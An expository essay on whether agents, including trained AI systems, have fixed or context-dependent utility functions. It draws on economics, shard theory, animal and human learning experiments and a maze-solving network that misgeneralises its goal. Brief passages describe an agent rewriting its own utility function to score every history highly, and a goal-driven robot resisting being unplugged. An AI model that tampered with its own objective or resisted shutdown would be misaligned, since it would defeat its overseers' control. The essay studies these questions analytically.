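The observer could arrange the extra charge herself, but she needs access to the software to reset the forecast. Without that access, she again cannot tell a goal from a belief. In Haskell's theory, a modeller can split m into a belief part and a taste part, but only under extra assumptions, and the split depends on which memories the modeller treats as the same when the physical state differs.

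Some theories let information enter the utility function directly. *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences* (2018) gives axioms for a utility function that varies with the information available to the decision maker, and no single cardinal utility function can represent the resulting behaviour over time. Anyone who applies such a model to a real agent still has to check that the information changed the agent's utility function and not only its expectations.

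### Folding the context into the outcome

We can rewrite any contextual utility function U(s, c) as a fixed one, V(x) = U(s, c), by treating each pair of an outcome s and a context c as a single, more detailed outcome x = (s, c). So the dispute over fixed and dynamic functions is partly about the domain, and it becomes a real disagreement only once both sides have said what counts as an outcome. DragonGod's definition of strong coherence, for instance, required a fixed function over states.

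The rewriting also hides a gap in the evidence. The observer has only seen the robot choose within a context, such as when it compared one parcel with another on the same cold day. Those choices would be the same if she added any amount k(c) to the utility of every outcome in context c, but k(c) affects how V ranks outcomes across contexts. Suppose the robot can spend its shift in a heated tunnel or outside in the cold, and would deliver 2 parcels and keep 20 points of charge either way. With exchange rates of 6 in the tunnel and 3 in the cold, V is 32 for the tunnel and 26 for the cold, so a robot that maximised V would spend up to 6 points of charge to use the tunnel. If she adds 10 to every outcome in the cold, V for the cold becomes 36, and the robot would spend up to 4 points to go outside, even though its choices at the depot would be the same.

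Letting the agent choose its context would fill some of this gap, but an agent can choose only its future contexts, not its past. Haskell avoids this problem by starting from preferences over pairs of a history and a plan, which include how the agent compares the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. If the theory started from separate preferences after each history, it would need further assumptions to connect them. The theory therefore needs comparisons across histories, even though no experiment can offer an agent a choice between two pasts.

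A contextual function also leaves open which context to use when evaluating future outcomes. On a warm morning, the robot can reserve a parcel listed at 4 points for an afternoon that will be cold. The parcel is worth 6 points by the robot's morning function, so it should reserve it, but only 3 by its afternoon function, so it shouldn't. V contains both functions, and if c is the context in which the outcome arrives, maximising V means using the afternoon function. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz argues instead that the preferences relevant to a choice are those the agent has when it chooses, and that it should treat its later self as it would treat another agent. A robot that follows its morning function will want to cancel the reservation after lunch, and somebody could charge it for the cancellation. Haskell's axioms avoid this conflict by requiring the agent always to agree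 with its future self.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that when an agent can rewrite its own utility function, its behavior depends on which function it uses to judge the future. An agent that judges future events by whatever function it will then have does best by adopting u′ = 1, which gives every possible history the highest score. An agent that judges them by its present function gains nothing from this change. If that function rewards delivering parcels, for example, a future full of undelivered parcels still scores badly. An agent that overlooks how a rewrite would affect its later actions is indifferent, so it may or may not rewrite itself at any step. All three agents could behave identically until they had the chance to rewrite their functions.

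### Every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took the freedom to choose a domain to its limit. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step, so no policy can get a higher total over the whole run. The same method works for any policy, so the claim that an agent maximises some utility function rules out no policy if the function may depend on the entire history. A policy that acts at random also maximises such a function if every action it might take scores 1. But any policy that chooses among the same actions with different probabilities scores equally well, so the function doesn't account for the probabilities.

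This does not contradict the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which requires preferences over every lottery, whereas a policy specifies only what the agent does after each history. No two histories are the same, so the agent never faces the same pair of options twice and cannot choose inconsistently between them.

The formula can fail when the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the courier's policy is to deliver one parcel and then dock, which ends the shift. If it idles instead of docking, the policy is to deliver two more parcels and then dock. Following the policy from the start earns 1 + 1 = 2. Delivering the first parcel, idling once, and then following the policy earns 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. So the courier's policy is not the best one under the function built to fit it. This can't happen with a fixed number of steps, because every deviation loses a point that the agent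 can't win back.

An earlier version of the construction avoids the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out to show that some reward function would make an agent behave as its user intends. It takes H to be the set of all histories with acceptable behaviour, and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in H. A co-author of that paper later proposed the same correction to Shah's formula, so that an agent earns nothing after its first deviation. Idling now earns the courier 1 instead of 4. The correction works for runs of any length, because an agent that has complied so far earns at least one more point by complying again and nothing by deviating. But once the courier has idled, every action scores 0, so the function no longer identifies what the policy would do next.

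Variable length can still cause trouble when there is a set of acceptable histories, H, instead of a single policy. Suppose one route gives the agent 2 rewards and always stays in H, while another has an even chance of giving 100 rewards or leaving H at once. An agent that maximises expected total reward will take the gamble, because its expected total is 50. If the agent instead receives a single reward at the end of the run for a history in H, the expected reward is 1 for the safe route and 0.5 for the gamble, so it will take the safe route.

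A neater repair for Shah's formula uses a point Schwarz makes about adding up utility over time. Eleven stages worth 1 each score higher than a single stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the single stage scores higher. The zero point, which is arbitrary for a single choice, matters once a choice can change the number of stages. The repair therefore scores each action that complies with the policy 0 and each deviation −1. The courier's policy totals 0, the highest possible score however long the shift lasts, and idling totals −1. After a deviation, the best course is still to do what the policy would do next. The technical objection therefore fails, and every deterministic policy maximises some function of this kind.

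Shah concluded that coherence theorems alone can't show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals, using the example of a robot that only twitches. The robot maximises a utility function in the sense above, but it isn't trying to twitch, and it wouldn't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. A robot that wanted to maximise its lifetime total of twitches might well resist.

### Restricting the domain

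Many people who use coherence arguments reply that they never meant utility over just anything. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* says that coherence concerns whether a system maximises utility over some specific things, which in its theorem are final states. The post shows that any policy can be made optimal if we may also choose rewards for earlier steps, because we can reward whatever the policy does at each step heavily enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

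The restriction does exclude some behaviour, such as falling for a money pump. Suppose the robot courier swaps a library parcel for a laboratory parcel, then that for a gym parcel, then that for the original library parcel, and gives up a point of charge at each swap. It ends with the parcel it started with and 3 points less charge, so no function of the parcel and the charge fits these trades if more charge is always better. A function that may also depend on the step number does fit them, by ranking the laboratory parcel highest at step 1, the gym parcel at step 2 and the library parcel at step 3. Under that function, none of the swaps is a mistake.

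But a utility function over states may be no more restrictive than one over histories. If the robot's state includes a log of everything it does, different histories always end in different states, so a function of the final state can reward any sequence of actions. For the claim to rule anything out, the observer has to choose a coarse domain, such as parcels delivered and charge left, before seeing the robot's choices. A coarse domain can leave out things the agent cares about. Schwarz's example is a chess player who values the win but also enjoys a novel position at move 23. So the choice of domain needs its own support. An engineer who trains a system only on final results has some reason to expect it to care about final results, but that reason comes from how people build the system, not from any representation theorem.

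### Simplicity and untried situations

One can instead leave the domain open and require the utility function to be useful. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that every behaviour maximises something, but proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. For the twitching robot, a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts everything it does. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the one with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate. For a chess program, however, asking which move would help it win is much faster than working through the source code by hand.

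Efficiency here can mean less computing or a shorter description, and a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. The amount of computing also depends on who is predicting. Shah objected that for many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. One commenter answered that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, since a mouse is goal-directed and harmless. Description length depends less on the observer, though it still varies by at most a constant with the programming language.

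Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a comparison of this sort into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each from behaviour alone. In general terms, the odds that something is an agent are

(odds before seeing the behaviour) × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

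They illustrated the method with the paths of an object in a small grid world. The calculation gives Shah's function no advantage. If someone spreads their initial belief over many possible utility functions, a function tailored to a single record gets only a tiny share of that belief, and fitting the record perfectly may not make up for that. The answer depends on how one spreads the belief, which is why the authors call their definition of agency relative.

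Behaviour in new situations gives a more direct test. Suppose the library's front door is locked. A robot that values deliveries will look for a side entrance, while one that replays a memorised route will bump into the door. Shah's function fits both, because U(h, a) gives 1 to whichever action the policy takes. But nobody can fill in this entry before knowing what the robot does at a locked door. Much of the emptiness comes from letting the observer complete the function afterwards, since a function written down beforehand, such as 6 points per parcel, commits the observer to a prediction that can fail.

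### What makes a dynamic function testable

A changing utility function can also be tested only if each version of it has to fit more than one choice. If the observer allows a new U_t for every purchase, some function will always fit each choice, so 25 budgets provide no test. If she allows only two contexts, warm and cold, a single function has to fit all the choices made in each context, and she can run GARP on each context separately. A contradiction between two cold days still counts against the hypothesis, but one between a warm day and a cold day no longer does. The 25 budgets therefore still provide a test, though a weaker one than if a single function had to fit them all.

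She must also be able to identify the context before the robot chooses, for example by reading a thermometer. She can't use "the robot was in a cautious mood" if her only evidence for the mood is that the robot refused a parcel. If the context lies inside the agent, or if she wants to predict several days ahead, she also needs to know how it changes. She could estimate the memory model's three numbers (the warm exchange rate of 6, the fall of 3 and the halving) from one month's choices and then try to predict the next month's. If she had to readjust the halving rule every week, the model would only restate the choices already in her notebook.

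A useful dynamic utility function therefore depends on a small context and changes by a known rule. The observer must be able to see the context in advance or infer it by a fixed rule. These requirements can conflict with accuracy, because a real agent may respond to hundreds of features of its situation. Its utility function would then be hard to find, but the claim that it has one would not be empty as long as the observer estimated the function on one set of choices and tested it on another.

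### Dynamic random utility

Economists have worked out what remains testable when the context is hidden and the law of change is unknown. In Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, an agent's utility function changes at random from one period to the next. The agent knows its current function, and the analyst sees only the choices. Call the first menu A₀ and the second A₁. The probability that the agent picks p₁ after picking p₀ is

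P(U₁ ranks p₁ highest in A₁, given that U₀ ranks p₀ highest in A₀)

U₀ and U₁ may be related in any way. If tastes tend to last, past choices predict present ones and, as *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026) states formally, change the analyst's assessment of current preferences. For example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to do so in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat. The first vote needn't have caused the second, since both can reflect the same underlying taste.

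Even a model this free can't fit every pattern of choices, because it lets a past choice matter only through what it reveals about the agent's tastes. Frick and colleagues illustrate this with two shops that normally sell one non-organic milk, x, and one organic milk, y. Both shops' customers have the same mix of tastes, and those tastes change in the same random way. One week the second shop also stocks another organic brand, z, and in both shops 80 per cent of customers buy x. The next week both shops sell only x and y. The model then requires the first week's buyers of x to split between the two milks in the same proportions at both shops.

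This follows from the rankings a buyer of x could have had. At the first shop, she might have ranked the milks x-y-z, x-z-y or z-x-y, since z wasn't available. At the second shop, she can't have ranked them z-x-y, because she would have bought z. But x had the same share at both shops, so z took no customers from it, and practically nobody had the ranking z-x-y. The two groups of buyers therefore had the same tastes in the first week, and the same random process governed how those tastes changed afterwards. If merely seeing z on the shelf changed what people bought a week later, as psychologists' "mere exposure effect" would suggest, the model would be wrong.

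A second restriction is that the odds of a lottery over menus can't affect what applicants later choose from a given menu. Suppose parents choose between two primary schools and then arrange after-school care. Parents at either school can keep the child at home or pay for a private centre, and school 1 also offers a basic programme. Under random utility, a longer menu can never make an existing option more popular. If 30 per cent of parents at school 1 choose the private centre and only 20 per cent at school 2 do, the figures seem to violate this rule, but the difference may arise because different kinds of parents chose each school. To learn what school 1's parents would do without the basic programme, one can look at parents who applied there, lost a lottery for places and ended up at school 2. In the model, the odds of that lottery don't affect these parents' later choices because any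 chance of a place attracts the same applicants.

Frick and colleagues proved that some random process of utility functions could have generated the choices if and only if the choices satisfy these two restrictions, a continuity condition, and the usual conditions for random expected utility after each history. This is a representation theorem for a dynamic utility function, and it does not require specifying any contexts.

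The model can also help tell a changing taste from a fixed one that the agent is still discovering. In the second case, the agent's current utility is its best estimate of a permanent one:

u_t = E[ũ | what the agent knows at time t]

where ũ is the permanent utility function and E stands for the expected value. Offer a shopper a binding order for two weeks. If she is learning about a fixed taste, she will never order organic milk for the first week and non-organic for the second when she could order either for both weeks. Whichever she now expects to like better, she expects to like better in both weeks. A shopper whose tastes really change might place the mixed order, because she might foresee going off organic milk. An observer who saw only her weekly purchases could mistake the learner for somebody with a dynamic utility function.

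These tests need a lot of data. Frick and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the choice frequencies after every history, from either a large population or one agent that faces the same decisions many times. People remember having taken part, but a tester can restart a language model from the same transcript thousands of times. One could show it an extra option that it almost never picks, remove the option, and check whether its later choices shift. The main version of the theory also assumes that choices don't affect later tastes. Habits break that assumption, and so would any memory that records the agent's own actions, although Frick and colleagues describe an extension that allows for such effects.

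### Counting the functions

Testability doesn't settle which kind of function a trained system is likely to have. One argument from AI safety forums uses counting to suggest that it will be contextual. If there are 10 outcomes, each with a utility of 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed functions. With three contexts there are 2³⁰ contextual functions, more than a million for every fixed one, and the ratio is far larger for realistic numbers of outcomes. Training starts from a random policy, so the argument goes, and random policies will almost always have contextual utility functions. Rewarding good performance need not change this, because for any agent with one lasting goal there is another that takes the same actions in training but wants something different at each step.

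The arithmetic is correct, but counting functions is the wrong measure because many of them describe identical behaviour, as the arbitrary k(c) showed. The ratio also depends on how finely one divides the contexts. Splitting the temperature into 100 bands instead of 3 raises it from 2²⁰ to 2⁹⁹⁰ without any change in the robot.

Counting patterns of choice would be better. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ ways to pick a favourite from each pair, and only about one in ten million of these is consistent with a ranking. If agents chose their patterns at random, almost none would have transitive preferences. Yet most participants in the budget experiment of Dembo and colleagues came close to maximising some utility function, so their choices were not drawn evenly from all the possibilities. The experiment shows that counting possible patterns can be a very poor guide to how often people's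 choices fit a utility function, but it covered only one kind of task, so it doesn't show that people's preferences stay the same across contexts.

Training doesn't select evenly from the possible functions either. Trained image classifiers do well on new photographs, even though nearly all the functions that fit their training examples would label new photographs more or less at random. The network's design and the training method heavily favour some functions over others, and we can't tell by counting functions whether the favoured ones stay the same across contexts.

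The claim about two agents that act alike in training is stronger and doesn't depend on the count. Suppose a courier always goes from the depot to the library, then the laboratory, then the charger. Its goal may be to reach the charger from the start, or its goal may change along the way, from the library when it is at the depot to the laboratory when it is at the library, and so on. If training never varied the route, reward could not have favoured one of these over the other. Opening a direct path from the depot to the charger would help distinguish them. This shows that good performance is compatible with a contextual utility function, but not that training usually produces one.

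## Why would learning produce values that depend on context?

Whether training tends to produce a contextual utility function depends on how training changes an agent. When an action is rewarded, reinforcement learning adjusts the parts of the agent that contributed to that action, which makes it more likely in similar situations.

### How reward strengthens a response

Suppose the courier robot's battery is low and it comes to a fork in the path. Two cues affect which way it turns. The number x₁ is 1 if the robot sees a charger to the right, −1 if it sees one to the left, and 0 if it sees none, and x₂ records the direction of the campus's north gate in the same way. Each cue has a weight, and the chance of turning right is

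P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

If the robot turns right and this earns it a reward r, a basic learning rule changes each weight by

change in w_i = η · r · (1 − P(right)) · x_i

where η sets the speed of learning. If a cue is absent, its x is 0 and its weight doesn't change, however large the reward. If both cues are present and point the same way, both weights grow, because the rule has no way of telling which of them the reward was "for".

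Suppose the charger always stood at the north gate in the simulator. The weights on the two cues start at 0 and grow equally until each is, say, 2, and the robot turns the right way 98 per cent of the time. On the real campus the charger is somewhere else, and at some forks the cues point in opposite directions and cancel out if they are equally strong. If the charger's signal is instead 1.5 nearby and 0.5 far away, the robot will head for the charger 73 per cent of the time when it is near and 27 per cent when it is far. Its makers never rewarded it for visiting the gate, but both the gate and the charger now influence its decisions, and which influence is stronger depends on the situation.

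The same rule would have weakened the robot's tendency to turn towards the gate if the simulator had moved the charger around. At a fork where the cues disagree, each rewarded turn towards the charger raises w₁ and lowers w₂. Forks where the cues agree soon barely change the weights, because 1 − P(right) is close to 0 once the robot nearly always turns the right way. Reinforcement can therefore produce one goal or several, depending partly on whether training ever separated the things that led to reward.

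### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of human values based on this kind of learning. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner was a postdoc, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, formed by reinforcement. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar situations.

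Pope and Turner suggest that shards begin as something like reflexes. A baby learns to grab juice that is in front of it. Once it can keep track of things out of sight, reward also strengthens turning round to reach juice behind it, and later the baby makes plans that end in juice. The resulting juice shard influences decisions most in situations similar to those where reward strengthened it, so its weight against other shards when they "bid" for plans depends on the situation.

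On the podcast AXRP, Pope divided human values into a tendency to think of certain plans first and a preference for some plans over others once they have come to mind. For example, someone trying to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body out. The interviewer objected that people also think first of whatever is easy or familiar, which hardly counts as a value. Pope answered that values differ from such habits partly in that people endorse them in themselves and partly in that others encourage them. People want to keep being good, but they may not mind taking a pill that makes them better at JavaScript than at Python. On this account, no sharp line separates values from habits, which makes the theory harder to test.

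### Learning which option is best in its pair

If people learn values within separate contexts, those values may be inconsistent when an unfamiliar choice requires comparing them. Psychologists have studied this without setting out to test shard theory. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues had 60 people learn by trial and error which symbol to pick in each of four fixed pairs.

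| What the pair involved | Average result of the better symbol | Average result of the worse symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Winning €1 or nothing | +75 cents | +25 cents |
| Winning 10 cents or nothing | +7.5 cents | +2.5 cents |
| Losing 10 cents or nothing | −2.5 cents | −7.5 cents |
| Losing €1 or nothing | −25 cents | −75 cents |

Afterwards, people chose between symbols from all the pairs, without seeing the results. They chose the better 10-cent winner in 71 per cent of its match-ups and the worse €1 winner in only 41 per cent, although the €1 symbol was worth over three times as much. They also chose the better 10-cent loser more often (56 per cent) than the worse 10-cent winner (42 per cent). People showed the same reversals when they chose directly between these symbols.

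A fixed utility function over money could explain why people preferred the 10-cent winner to the €1 winner, provided that winning €1 adds less than three times as much utility as winning 10 cents. But no such function explains why they preferred a symbol that loses 10 cents a quarter of the time to one that wins 10 cents a quarter of the time, when neither does anything otherwise. Anyone who knows the odds and prefers more money to less should choose the second symbol.

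Bavard and colleagues explained the reversals with a model in which each outcome teaches the person a mixture of two numbers:

R = ω · (1 for the better outcome possible in that pair, 0 for the worse) + (1 − ω) · (euros won or lost)

The average fitted value of ω in the final test was 0.5. At that weight, winning 10 cents counts as 0.55 and winning €1 counts as 1. The better 10-cent winner is worth 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41, and the worse €1 winner is worth 0.25. The better 10-cent loser is worth 0.36 and the worse 10-cent winner 0.14, so the model produces both reversals.

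The researchers compared models using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Across the whole experiment, the mixture scored 288.5 and a model with a fixed, diminishing utility for money scored 300.8. In the learning phase alone, they were nearly level, at 180.5 and 180.2. Only the unfamiliar pairings showed that the fixed function was wrong. Rescaling also had a benefit, since people with a higher ω learned the 10-cent pairs better, though they did worse in the final test.

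Later experiments on rescaling were larger. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned about pairs of symbols worth up to 10 points or up to 1 point. When people chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75, they picked the 10-point symbol only 42 per cent of the time. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* used a similar task with 561 participants in several countries. They chose the better symbol about 80 per cent of the time whether the average difference was 5 points or 0.5, as one would expect if they were learning mainly which symbol in each pair was better.

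Molinaro and Collins suggest an explanation closer to a fixed utility function, in which people value both the points and the success of having picked the best option available. Their model described only 34 per cent of the 800 people, though that was more than any of its four rivals. A fixed function of points and success could therefore account for what people learned, but it doesn't justify their choices in the test. When a new pair appeared, picking the 10-point symbol would have given them both more points and the success of picking the best option. People went wrong because they relied on values they had stored in another context.

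An even simpler explanation may be that people come to prefer whatever they have chosen often, as Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) propose in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*. In their basic task, the best symbols in two pairs were rewarded equally often, but one was paired with a symbol rewarded almost as often and the other with a symbol rewarded much less often. When people chose between the two best symbols, 73 per cent took the one that had had the worse alternative. That fits rescaling, but people had also picked this symbol more often during learning, because its alternative was easy to reject. In another version, people saw the pair with the closer alternative 50 times and the other pair 30 times. The preference reversed, and 29 per cent took the symbol with the worse alternative. That alternative was now rewarded 40 per cent of the time instead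 of 20, but this should only have weakened the original preference, not reversed it.

Across 15 datasets, including the one from Bavard and colleagues, a model that combined reward with repetition did better than the rescaling models and the success-based model. People also gave higher ratings to symbols they had chosen more often, so the effect of repetition wasn't just a habit of clicking. If Wagner and colleagues are right, a dynamic utility function could describe these people by using a small memory to count past choices, though it would be hard to say whether that count measures a value or a habit.

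### Food learned while hungry

For animals, the context that matters can be internal, such as hunger. Researchers trained starlings to peck at one signal for food when hungry and at another when already fed. The birds later preferred the signal they had learned while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews this result and similar ones in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. Effort during learning has a similar effect. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings preferred a signal they had learned by making 16 short flights to one that had required four, although both led to the same food.

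A small change to the learning rule can produce this pattern. Suppose the bird updates a signal's stored value V after each meal r by

change in V = η · (h · r − V)

where h is 2 when the bird is hungry and 1 when it is fed. The stored values settle at 2r and r, and the bird prefers the signal with the higher one even if it has just eaten. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reproduces the animals' preferences with a more detailed model of this kind.

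Some animal choices that look irrational no longer do once the outcomes include hunger. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) offered starlings a larger meal after a longer delay or a smaller one after a shorter delay. The birds' preference seemed to depend on which inferior third option was also available, a classic sign of irrationality. But the third options provided different amounts of food, so the birds were hungrier in one treatment than in the other. When the researchers gave extra food to even out the birds' hunger, they found no difference in preference, though with only six birds per group they could have missed a small difference. The preference did shift when they removed the third option and changed only how much the birds ate. One fixed utility function of food and hunger could describe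 all these choices.

The preference for signals learned while hungry is harder to explain this way. The bird's present hunger is the same whichever signal it picks, and so is the food. The function would have to give a meal extra value because the bird was hungry when it learned the signal. We can define such a function, but it's hard to see what the bird gains by maximising it. Kacelnik and colleagues suggest that the learning rule itself is useful, since food in the wild usually matters more when animals find it in hard times.

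Context dependence could also come from a false belief, such as a mistaken memory of how good each source was, but another experiment in the review makes this less likely. Starlings learned one pair of signals with delays of 5 and 10 seconds and another with delays of 10 and 20. Given the two 10-second signals, they preferred the one that had been the better of its pair. Other birds were indifferent between a 10-second signal that had been the worse of its pair and a 14-second signal that had been the better. Yet they could tell these delays apart, because they preferred the 10-second signal when they met both in the same context. However, Houston and Wiesner (2020), in *Gains v. losses, or context dependence generated by confusion?*, showed that ordinary memory errors are enough to produce a related result in starlings, so mistaken memory may explain some of these effects.

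### A network in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for context-dependent goals inside a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so training never separated finding cheese from going to the corner, as with the courier's charger and gate. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and headed for the corner in others.

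They tested whether features of the maze predicted the network's choice between the cheese and the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, the routes to the two split at a square where the network had to choose. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner, few steps from the splitting point, or close to that point in a straight line.

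An agent with two goals can still have a fixed utility function. A simple one for this network gives one value to the cheese and another to the corner, and subtracts a fixed amount for every step. It correctly predicts that the network will go for cheese that is only a few steps away. But it also predicts that the network will favour the cheese when the corner is many steps away, because steps to the corner reduce utility as much as steps to the cheese. Predictions based only on the number of steps to the corner were right 70.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". This is evidence against the simple function but doesn't refute it, because the distance to the corner could shift the odds without changing which outcome is more likely.

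The effect of straight-line distance is also hard to explain with a fixed utility function, because the network can't go through walls. Perhaps the network used that distance as a rough estimate of walking distance, in which case the error was in its model of the maze, not its goals. The effect was also inconsistent across networks. Mini and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13 networks whose training had confined the cheese to corner blocks of different sizes. All 13 were less drawn to cheese that was more steps away, but only nine were less drawn to cheese that was farther from the splitting point in a straight line.

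A fixed utility function could fit better if it valued cheese more the closer the cheese was to the corner. Such a function would define outcomes in more detail, and it would fit much of the data because reward had strengthened the attractions to cheese and to the corner together during training.

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, the network's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40 per cent of mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to send the network to a spot the researchers had picked. They could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the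 pull of the corner at the same time, without either change interfering with the other.

These interventions are good evidence that the network processes the two attractions partly separately. They are weaker evidence against a fixed utility function, since any agent that seeks cheese has to represent where the cheese is. The intervention that weakened the attraction to cheese usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have changed what the network perceived rather than its goals.

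Later researchers have used mazes to control more precisely what training leaves ambiguous. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), one maze generator puts the cheese in a random place with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise, so α sets how often the cheese is away from the corner. Minimax regret training minimizes the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible result. An agent that runs to an empty corner falls far short, so this objective gives weight to such mazes even when they are so rare that they hardly affect the average reward. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to reach an object such as a red cross, sometimes with another object present that has no effect on reward. An agent could learn to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses, and the 12 combinations of colour and shape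 make it possible to tell which.

### Is shard theory specific enough?

Critics of shard theory have asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether neurons move between shards during training, and how anyone would recognise a shard from the outside. Nobody can answer these questions without a mathematical definition. AI researcher Richard Ngo has complained that shard theory isn't a theory or even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics.

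Shard theory's defenders reply that it rules some things out, because a shard should be active only in situations like those where reward strengthened it. In well-known experiments, people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Shard theory explains this by a history of reward for deferring to such people. Unusual obedience around small dogs would be evidence against the theory. It would also be evidence against most other theories of learning, so the example shows that shard theory rules something out, but not that it does better than its rivals. Turner also rejects the comparison with a set of heuristics because, to Turner, that phrase suggests many shallow statistical rules side by side, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

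Pope holds that genes set up the brain's initial structure but specify little of its behaviour, so values form mostly through learning. Critics also point out that genetic differences account for a considerable part of the differences in people's adult values, and the family they grew up in for much less. This evidence counts less against Pope's view than it seems to, because such studies nearly always compare people within one culture and so can't measure what the culture teaches everyone. Genes could also influence values through learning, by changing what a person finds rewarding or which situations the person ends up in.

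Ngo's main criticism is that the theory leaves out how separate influences become organised. Pope and Turner wrote that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Ngo thinks the interesting question is how such simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals, and how those combine again, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. For instance, many impulses to care about other people might grow into a general commitment to maximising welfare. Another critic noted that the theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is near, and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents. It doesn't describe the steps between, so it seems to replace the question of how a mind becomes an agent with the question of how its parts do.

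Turner agreed that the gap is substantial, but denied ignoring the question and pointed to an earlier essay on how a trained system's values might develop. Turner had stopped writing up the theory and turned to experiments, partly because nobody had yet confirmed its basic claim that real trained systems develop several influences, each tied to particular situations. The maze study supports that claim for one small network, but that network only chooses between cheese and a corner, so it offers little chance to see how a larger number of influences become organised. Whether they eventually merge into a single goal is a separate dispute.

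## How does the way an agent decides affect whether a utility function describes it?

Many economists would say that how an agent decides makes no difference. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player solves the equations of motion, although no player does. Similarly, if an agent chooses as if it maximised a utility function, how it arrives at its choices may not matter.

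Whether this defence works depends on which predictions we need. Agents that decide in different ways can make the same choices for years, then behave differently from one another when their environment changes. The courier robot could work in any of these four ways.

| Procedure | How the robot picks an action |
|---|---|
| Planner | It predicts where each action leads and takes the one with the best result. |
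| Stored table | It looks up its situation and takes the action listed there. |
| Bidding influences | It adds up the bids of whichever influences the situation triggers. |
| Committee | It makes a change only if every member agrees. |

### A planner and a table

The depot has a red door, which leads to the library, and a blue door, which leads to the laboratory. One courier, a planner, uses a map of the corridors to work out where each door leads and takes the one that gets its parcel to the right address. Another courier has only a table with two entries, red for library parcels and blue for laboratory parcels. The observer sees the two robots make the same choices every day.

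Then builders reroute the corridors so the red door leads to the laboratory and the blue door to the library. Both robots receive the new map, but the second doesn't use it.

| Parcel's address | Both robots, old corridors | Planner, new corridors | Table, new corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Red | Blue | Red |
| Laboratory | Blue | Red | Blue |

Two utility functions fit everything the observer saw before the building work. One gives 1 if a parcel reaches its address and 0 if it doesn't. The other gives 1 for taking the red door with a library parcel or the blue door with a laboratory parcel. After the rerouting, only the first fits the robot that plans, and only the second fits the robot that uses a table. So if the observer knew how each robot decided, she would know whether to score its deliveries or its movements.

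A bigger table, with an entry for every combination of map and address, could hide the difference. That takes four entries for two doors, 4,320 for six doors and six buildings, and about 36 million for ten of each. A robot with the complete table would take the right door after any rerouting, and a utility function over deliveries would describe it as well as it describes the planner. So using a lookup table doesn't by itself prevent a utility function from describing the robot. The function fails when the table has no entry for the new situation and the robot uses an old entry instead.

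*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a general version of this problem, in which an observer knows how an agent behaves but not its model of the world. Given that uncertainty, the paper aims to find all the actions the agent might take after its environment changes.

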